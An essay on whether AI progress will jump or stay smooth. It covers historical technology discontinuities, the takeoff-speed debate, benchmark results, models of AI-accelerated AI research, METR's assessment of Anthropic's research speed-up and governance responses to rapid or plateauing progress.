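| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
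| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Four of the ten events were faster ways of crossing the Atlantic. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains why measures like crossing speed tend to jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner six years later, so it would have been only slightly ahead of the trend if it could have crossed the ocean. Aircraft kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the record for crossing speed until 1919, when one could fly far enough to cross without stopping. By then aircraft were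 about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who had tracked both speed and range could have predicted the jump.

Other jumps happened because someone wanted an extreme product. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but they were small and could hit only targets as large as a city. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and never filled its holds. Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors came instead from recent discoveries in physics.

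Measures of a single feature jumped more often than broader ones. The 16 trends for product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Even nuclear weapons may not have made explosions cheaper. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, compared with $10,500 for a ton of TNT. The survey included two measures of AI, the strength of chess programs and error in image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years, though the image recognition trend had only two years of data from before the neural network AlexNet won a 2012 contest.

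Growth was often faster after a jump. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 jumped at the same time as at least one of the changes. The highest temperature of superconduction rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

Because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump, its figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average for all technologies. The odds also depend on whether one counts by year or by new record. The trends averaged 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or a 1% chance per decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, which implies a 13% chance over ten new records. In AI, where new models set records several times a year, ten records take much less than a decade.

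Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress is also awkward for a technology that improves this fast. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a ten-year jump would be a billionfold increase. A one-year jump would be only eightfold, too small for AI Impacts to include in its survey, yet it could surprise people by taking AI from tasks of two working days to tasks of more than three weeks.

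### A missing insight or a slightly worse version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that a few small changes in the design of a mind could produce a sudden leap in ability across many fields, and his main example is human evolution. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he describes human brains as effectively discontinuous with those of chimpanzees, although the two species share about 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago. The changes that made our ancestors better at chipping stone and outwitting one another were also enough for physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and humans can now build nuclear power stations even though natural selection never favoured that ability directly.

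Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes an extreme case in which AI stays far below human level until a single insight turns a pattern-matching program into one with true intelligence.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this in 2008, thinks progress rarely depends so much on one discovery. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research finding that most innovation is "lots of little things". Citations of academic papers also don't suggest that a few large leaps dominate any field. He therefore thinks human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning. He also thought it was probably at least a century away, but his argument about small steps doesn't depend on that date. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson adds that projects rarely keep a powerful technology secret for long.

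Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to have enormous effects but not to make a sudden leap. He argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an incredibly capable system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the world. He thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers try to make every version as useful as possible, so an easy improvement in usefulness shouldn't go undiscovered for long.

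Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version will usually exist but denies that it must have almost the same effect. An hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, there was a reactor that almost sustained itself. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.99 further splits, one initial split leads to about 100 in total and the reaction dies out. At 1.01, the number of splits in each generation grows about 20,000-fold over a thousand generations. Only the second reactor could run a power station, even though the two are nearly identical. Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow institutions to keep weaker AI systems from changing much before the decisive one arrives.

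Since then, flawed AI systems have found paying customers well before any system could do everything a person can, which supports Christiano on one point. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But this growth is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view if the threshold he has in mind is still ahead. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that general AI would arrive in a jump and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Christiano himself gave the sudden version about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

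### How fast a continuous takeoff can be

Even the slow takeoff in this disagreement would not give society plenty of time. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. At its usual growth of about 3% a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which no large economy has sustained.

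Suppose growth starts at 3% a year and the growth rate doubles every two years. After about seven years, the economy will have doubled within the previous four. Less than three years later, it will have doubled within a single year. This path has no jumps and counts as slow by Christiano's definition, but most of the acceleration would happen before a government that took five years to pass a law could respond.

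### Sudden effects from steady progress

Steady improvement can also cause a sudden change in what a system is good for. If a task has n steps and a system gets each one right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability

P = p^n

If every step in a 100-step task matters, errors are independent, and the system never recovers from one, then 97% reliability per step gives a success rate of about 5%. At 99% per step the rate is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%.

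The table assumes that the error rate per step halves every six months.

| Month | Errors per step (%) | 100-step tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 18 | 0.75 | 47 |
| 24 | 0.38 | 69 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 83 |

In the first six months, the system's success rate on the task barely rises above zero. Over the following year it climbs from almost zero to about half, although the error rate per step falls at the same pace throughout. The number of steps the system can complete with a 50% chance of success also doubles every six months, so exponential growth in the time horizon is compatible with sudden change on any particular task.

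Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, which makes a true jump possible. Suppose a system makes errors in 3% of steps but learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of them. Its effective error rate falls to 0.3%, and its success rate on the 100-step task rises from 5% to 74%. In the table, steady progress takes more than a year and a half to produce the gain that this one new skill brings.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

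AI researchers had a similar argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected examples of such abilities. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size.

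Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer was exactly right. Under that rule, a model that gets 50% of digits right will get a five-digit sum right about 3% of the time, and one that gets 90% right will get it right 59% of the time. When Schaeffer and his colleagues instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

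Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump, and that some jumps can be predicted. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that when they briefly trained small models on a task, the ability appeared in smaller models than it would have without that training. In some cases, they could use this shift to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability.

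The practical effect can still be sudden when a smoother score shows gradual improvement. A bank has no use for a payment with even one wrong digit. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that a forecaster should track the errors in each digit, but the bank will still decide whether to use the system based on whether it gets the whole payment right.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

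AI Impacts' method requires at least two earlier results, so Astra's score is the first it could assess. From March to July, the best score rose by about 7 points a month. Astra added 32.5 points in six weeks, which puts it about three months ahead of a straight-line trend. But when ability improves steadily, percentage scores rise fastest in the middle of the range. By the logistic formula used for FrontierMath, ability rose by about 1.1 units a month before July and 1.0 afterwards, so Astra was on trend.

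A score near zero provides almost no information about the underlying ability, so nobody knows how fast that ability was growing before March. A model that understood most of each puzzle but always failed at the end could have scored about as badly as one that understood nothing. The rise from 0.5% to 30% may therefore resemble the middle rows of the table of 100-step tasks. Once developers knew what the test looked like, they also had several months to train models on similar puzzles.

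The score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model the puzzles and manages its memory. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which allows a fair comparison between companies. On the same day, ARC Prize measured 99.9% for Astra with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. Changing the harness affected the score more than switching from Opus 5 to Astra did.

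Bunched releases explain little of the rise, since months separated the three results. How much scale contributed is unknown because neither company has published how much computing it used for these models. A general jump in capability is unlikely, because Astra scored 167 on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, which is close to the pace of recent years. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 probably reflects one ability passing a threshold, much as aircraft entered the transatlantic record once they had enough range.

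### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be a jump on some measures but not on others. AISI found it above the earlier trend on cyber tasks. Todd reports that it made about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. But outside estimates put it near the trend on Epoch's index. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites one of these estimates, a chart by Naam, as a reason for calm.

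The outside estimate for Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, was about 161, and Todd had heard that this was slightly too high. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and a trend of 14 points a year from there would have reached about 159 by April. Mythos Preview was therefore at most a month or two ahead of the trend.

A reader of Todd's post pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data, which Naam had converted to Epoch's scale. The results may differ mainly because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, whereas Naam compared it with the best models from every company. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index, so a large step for the company could have brought it level with the field without moving the field much above its trend.

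The model's size may explain part of that step. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous model, so Todd infers that it was about five times as large. Training a model of that size on the same amount of text would take about five times as much computing, an increase that would take roughly thirteen months at the growth rate Epoch estimated in 2024. If so, Anthropic brought forward progress that it couldn't repeat two months later. Price is weak evidence of size, though, because a company can also charge more when chips are scarce or no competing product is as good.

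The timing of releases can also create an apparent jump. Suppose a company's models improve by 1.2 points a month. The company finishes one model in January but holds it back until April, then finishes another in May and releases it at once. A chart of release dates will show nearly five points of progress in one month, even though the models improved at a constant rate. Todd makes a related point about Mythos Preview, whose six months' worth of progress took two months if one counts to its limited release, or three if one counts to a fuller one.

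Todd thinks the most likely explanation is a fluke or an unusually large training run. He also considers whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but thinks the effect was still too small to explain the result. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, which work best in programming and mathematics. That would fit a model that was further ahead in hacking than overall. Later results on Epoch's index count against the idea that Mythos Preview started a faster trend, since Astra was close to the old trend five months later. The cyber result still matters, because an attacker needs skill at hacking, not a high average across many benchmarks.

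### What a model of diffusion can absorb

A diffusion model can account for a jump in capability that starts a new adoption curve. In the Norton–Bass model of successive generations, even a much better product begins with no users, and its adoption rises smoothly from there. The first intercontinental missile was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in speed, but the countries that wanted such missiles still needed years to build them. The model works less well when a company adds a new capability to a product that hundreds of millions of people already use, because most of the adoption happened before the jump.

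Waiting for warning signs before preparing fails if a sudden jump in capability causes harm before anyone responds. Suppose a hospital group starts to strengthen its defences when AI has reached a tenth of the hacking ability that would endanger it, and that the work takes a year. If that ability doubles every four months, the group has about thirteen months and finishes just in time. If a single new model brings the whole tenfold increase, it has no time. But a group that needed two years would be too late even if Christiano is right and every new model is only slightly better than the last.

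## AI that speeds up AI research

A technology's performance usually levels off because each improvement takes more research than the last. AI might avoid this for a time, since AI systems can do some of the research and better systems can do more of it. Whether this feedback loop would keep accelerating or fade depends on which effect is stronger, and a model from growth economics describes both.

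### A model of the loop

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much a given amount of computing achieves. A doubles when developers need half as much computing for the same result. Let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × E^a × A^(−b)

The constant c sets the starting pace. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but researchers often duplicate one another's work, so a may be lower. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1 and effort stays the same, the pace halves when A doubles.

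While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(a − b)

Growth speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if b is larger. The table assumes the first doubling takes eight months, about the pace Epoch estimated in 2024 for language models.

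| Doublings of A | Years if a − b = 0.2 | Years if a − b = 0 | Years if a − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 13.3 | 67.3 |
| Endless | 5.2 | never | never |

At 0.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. At −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, but software still improves 32-fold in the first four and a half years, so even this weak loop doesn't plateau soon.

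Nothing real can double endlessly in five years. Every task needs some minimum amount of computation, experiments take time to run, and new chips have to come from factories. One can add such a limit with the bracket from the logistic equation, where K is the ceiling:

growth rate of A = c × A^(a − b) × (1 − A/K)

The result is again an S-curve, but percentage growth rises at first instead of falling from the start as it does in an ordinary logistic curve. With a − b at 0.2, it rises until A reaches a sixth of the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the present level, percentage growth rises for about 17 doublings of A. If the ceiling is only 20 times the present level, it rises for fewer than two, which few people would call an explosion. A runaway loop therefore requires both strong returns to research and a ceiling far above the present level.

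### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate the ratio r = a/b, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The loop speeds up if r is above 1. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software whose history it could reconstruct. It found an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which had some of the best data, and about 1.4 for computer vision.

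Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and judged that r could well be above 1. In a later paper with Tom Houlden, Davidson used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If b is 1, the median is the first case in the table above, and Epoch's chess figure is the last. Each doubling would take 52% longer than the one before at the low end of Davidson's range, and a sixth as long at the high end. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten.

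These estimates are too uncertain to show whether r is above or below 1. They also come from periods when people did the research with increasing amounts of computing power. If progress that came from the extra computing was attributed to research effort, the estimates of r would be too high.

### Computing, ideas and people

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments they can run. To include this limit in the equation, suppose research effort, E, depends on both the number of AI researchers and the computing available for experiments, with weights s and 1 − s. If computing stays fixed, E grows in proportion to A^s instead of A, and the growth rate depends on A^(s × a − b). With a at 1.2 and b at 1, the loop speeds up only if s is above 0.83, so a weight on computing of more than about a sixth would slow it.

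The usual reply is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. That is true of small experiments, but some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at full scale. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question with data on spending at four AI companies. In their main analysis, companies could readily substitute researchers for computing, but when Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of experiments on the best models, they found almost no room for substitution.

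The claim that ideas get harder to find has better evidence, but people often infer too much from it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) showed that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet density doubled about 21 times in that time, while research effort doubled only about 4 times. That is about 5 doublings of density per doubling of effort, or an r of about 5, far above the level at which a loop would speed up. For productivity in the American economy, the paper's results imply an r of about 0.3, which is below that level. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so that fact alone cannot show that AI research will slow.

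The remaining objection is that people must still do part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated what the eightfold increase would mean for a researcher's total output if each line were as useful as before. In every model he tried, coding agents more than doubled that output. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

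A reader's comment on Kwa's note shows how much depends on the useful-lines assumption. If half of a researcher's time went to work other than coding, and every line of code needed a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. For an eightfold rise, other work could have taken at most an eighth of the time. Either other work limits code output less than it seems to, or much of the extra code does little for research. The reader suggests that engineers may be testing more ideas and finding good ones about as often as before.

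Choosing which ideas to test may be the hardest part of AI research to automate, because it depends on judgment, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models have weak judgment. If good judgment stays scarce, adding more agents will produce more experiments but few additional useful findings.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has begun concerns a single company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

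METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They saw data on training, computing, headcount, spending on agents, and the efficiency of the company's methods, as well as test scores for unreleased models. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to those models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on non-public evidence, METR judges overall that models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3.

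Unreleased models account for part of the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. Anyone who looked only at public models would have had weaker evidence that the pace had changed.

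The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

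METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant. They said it could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although they saw "signs of life".

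Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People can also be wrong about the direction of the effect. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still overestimate how much they help.

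METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in methods, data or computing, including computing for experiments, that would stop further progress within 12 months. This part of the assessment is the most relevant to the objections above, but METR isn't confident in it. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it, which they did. The evidence METR could not describe includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for later models. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to fit much of this evidence together.

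Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

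An outsider therefore has to decide how far to trust METR. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that companies might deny it access in the future if it criticised redactions. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. In METR's favour, the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

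METR has also contradicted Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and poorly framed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August edition that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

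### A late arrival of reasoning training

A company's AI progress can double in pace without a feedback loop. The blogger nostalgebraist points out, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the pace of progress on Epoch's index also roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled and then stayed about constant. The industry as a whole did not speed up a second time. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be the same gain from reasoning training, about a year later.

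This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies, and it fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is also compatible with METR's finding about computing, since a company can move computing from one kind of training to another without increasing the total any faster. It is harder to reconcile with the guess that AI now causes 80% of the acceleration, but most of the evidence for that guess isn't public.

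The pace of progress from here should show which of the two explanations is right. A new training method raises the pace once and then yields smaller gains, whereas a feedback loop in which a exceeds b keeps raising the pace. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, cites some evidence that certain growth rates had recently risen further as one reason METR might have underestimated the acceleration, but it gives no figures for those rates.

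### The AI Futures update

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward. They count AI researchers as superhuman roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if its human team were the best in the world. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than the others, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

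They converted METR's result into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This matches a simple calculation, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They put that level five months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027* and used several methods to extend the trend.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
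| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only cases that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

They also cite a small model by Davidson that would put the date in 2027 if software improvements alone can sustain an accelerating loop.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself, and an error in those would shift several dates together. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the full model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. A result this unlikely under the model may mean that the model is wrong, as Lifland and colleagues conclude, or that the measurement is. If one starts from METR's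 1.4 for all developers and keeps the 80%, AI's contribution is only about 1.3-fold, which would be much less surprising.

If the 1.7 figure is right, though, the effect is larger than it sounds. Suppose half of past progress came from extra computing, which AI doesn't yet speed up. Software must then improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. If the pace of software progress grows with the square root of research labour, because researchers compete for chips and duplicate one another's work, that takes almost six times the labour. On these assumptions, each employee would have to become several times as productive to produce METR's result. Lifland and colleagues make the same point without these numbers.

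### Naam's case against a runaway

In September, before METR reported, Naam argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A weaker loop would still help. Suppose that, as in Yudkowsky's reactor example, each improvement leads to further ones, but only 0.1 to 0.2 of them on average. The whole chain then adds 11 to 25% to the original gain before it dies out.

Naam distinguishes AI that makes researchers more productive, AI that works with growing independence but faces diminishing returns, and a runaway loop, which requires increasing returns. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but doubts that this alone would cause a runaway loop. In the model above, full automation makes E proportional to A but doesn't make a larger than b. Other writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for any of these stages. Naam refers readers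 to a guide by the economist Tom Cunningham for a survey of the definitions.

Much of Naam's evidence concerns how far AI is from doing research alone. OpenAI's models completed, without human help, 86% of the internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. A project of 20 such tasks in a row would succeed 5% of the time if errors were independent and nobody corrected them. In Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own. The short time horizons inside OpenAI, which Naam returned to in November, also suggest that AI is far from doing research alone.

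These figures are consistent with METR's. Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, so they can benefit from an agent that fails often if its mistakes are easy to spot. How often an agent succeeds without help is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up a human team, but it is the right measure when a forecast has AI replacing the team, as the AI Futures forecast does within about a year. As long as people have to supervise part of the work, they limit the team's speed, and the cycle of AI improving AI still depends on them.

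Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is harder to reconcile with METR's findings. If AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast, it contributes about 40% of current progress, well above a tenth or a fifth. A large contribution now could still be followed by diminishing returns, so this doesn't show that the loop will run away. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

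### The measurement that would separate them

Telling these views apart using the index of capabilities will take time. If Anthropic's pace stays at 1.9 times its old level for another year, the company will make as much progress as it used to make in 1.9 years. If the pace instead doubles steadily over that year, it will make about 2.7 years' worth. The confidence interval for the past year's pace runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old level, so even a difference this large could be hard to detect. More models and better tests would narrow the interval, but Anthropic's current benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

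A more direct test would record how much computing a company needs to train a model that reaches a given score on a fixed set of tasks. Each time that amount halves, software has doubled. If software now doubles every four months, the next two doublings would take about 3.5 and 3 months in a loop with a − b at 0.2, and 4.6 and 5.3 months in one with a − b at −0.2. The two cases would be clearly distinguishable in a little over a year. The test would also need to track the number of researchers, their spending on agents, and the computing they used for experiments, because a company could shorten the doublings by hiring people or buying chips.

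Trials inside AI companies could measure AI's contribution more convincingly than polls, because they wouldn't depend on people's impressions of their own speed. A company could randomly choose which of its smaller research projects get the newest model and which get last year's, then compare how long they take to reach the same result. This would miss benefits that spread from one project to another, and managers might refuse to slow some of their teams down while competing with other companies.

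METR has already seen much of the information the computing test needs, including Anthropic's historical data on the efficiency of its methods. Anthropic could publish the trend as an index starting at 100, which would show competitors how fast it was progressing without revealing its methods. Outsiders need such figures from at least two companies to distinguish a strengthening feedback loop from one company's successful year.

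## What governance would follow from a plateau

Governments have to write rules for AI before anyone knows whether its progress will speed up or level off. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but know too little about its effects to say how. By the time they know, firms and households have built their routines around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to reverse.

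In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) describes a similar dilemma for AI. Early rules may be badly designed and obstruct progress, while late ones may mean living with high risks. Research could resolve the dilemma, but he thinks the research could easily take decades to mature.

The dilemma is milder when adoption is gradual. Take the tool in the earlier example, which spreads to 80% of firms along a logistic curve. Regulators notice a problem in year 2, when about 4% of firms use it, and need two years to pass a law. The law takes effect when 21.5% of firms use the tool, so nearly three-quarters of the eventual users can still comply from the start. Suppose instead that a software company adds the tool to a program most firms already have, and use rises from 4% to 60% within months. By the time the same law takes effect, three-quarters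 of the eventual users have built their work around the tool.

Gradual progress in capability also gives people a chance to learn from the failures of weak systems before strong ones exist, and a jump takes that chance away. But even smooth progress can be too fast for a legislature. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

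### Low plateaus, high plateaus and slow adoption

AI capability might stop improving near today's level, for instance because investors cut spending or developers ran out of useful data. During such a low plateau, adoption would continue for years, and regulators could study systems that had stopped changing.

AI might instead stop improving only once it can do whole office jobs or run research projects alone. On the way to such a high plateau, governments would face most of the problems that uninterrupted progress would bring. Afterwards, they would have to live with very capable systems permanently.

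AI capability might instead keep rising while most firms adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Job losses would then be gradual, but attacks and accidents at developers could still come early.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan's slides summarize the policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In cybersecurity, it came from paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and installing fixes quickly, not from restricting who could use a computer. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor also make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

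Their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists three features of drastic, or "extraordinary", measures: they act on harms that haven't happened yet, restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. A measure doesn't need all three to qualify, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be.

Their main example is nonproliferation, or keeping a dangerous capability from spreading. They argue that because rivals can match the best AI models within months, a government serious about this would have to keep adding restrictions. It would license new models, then restrict open-weight ones, and perhaps control where researchers could work. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these restrictions ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

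They also point to the history of encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison makes their argument look stronger than it is, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a program that finds security flaws is about as useful to attackers as to defenders. But they don't reject every restriction; they consider export controls on chips modest, and think that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

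Thompson objects that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, which he thinks justifies stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many defences work wherever an attack comes from. That is persuasive for attacks that use stolen passwords or unpatched software, but less so for a kind of attack nobody has imagined, particularly if a jump in capability makes it possible without warning.

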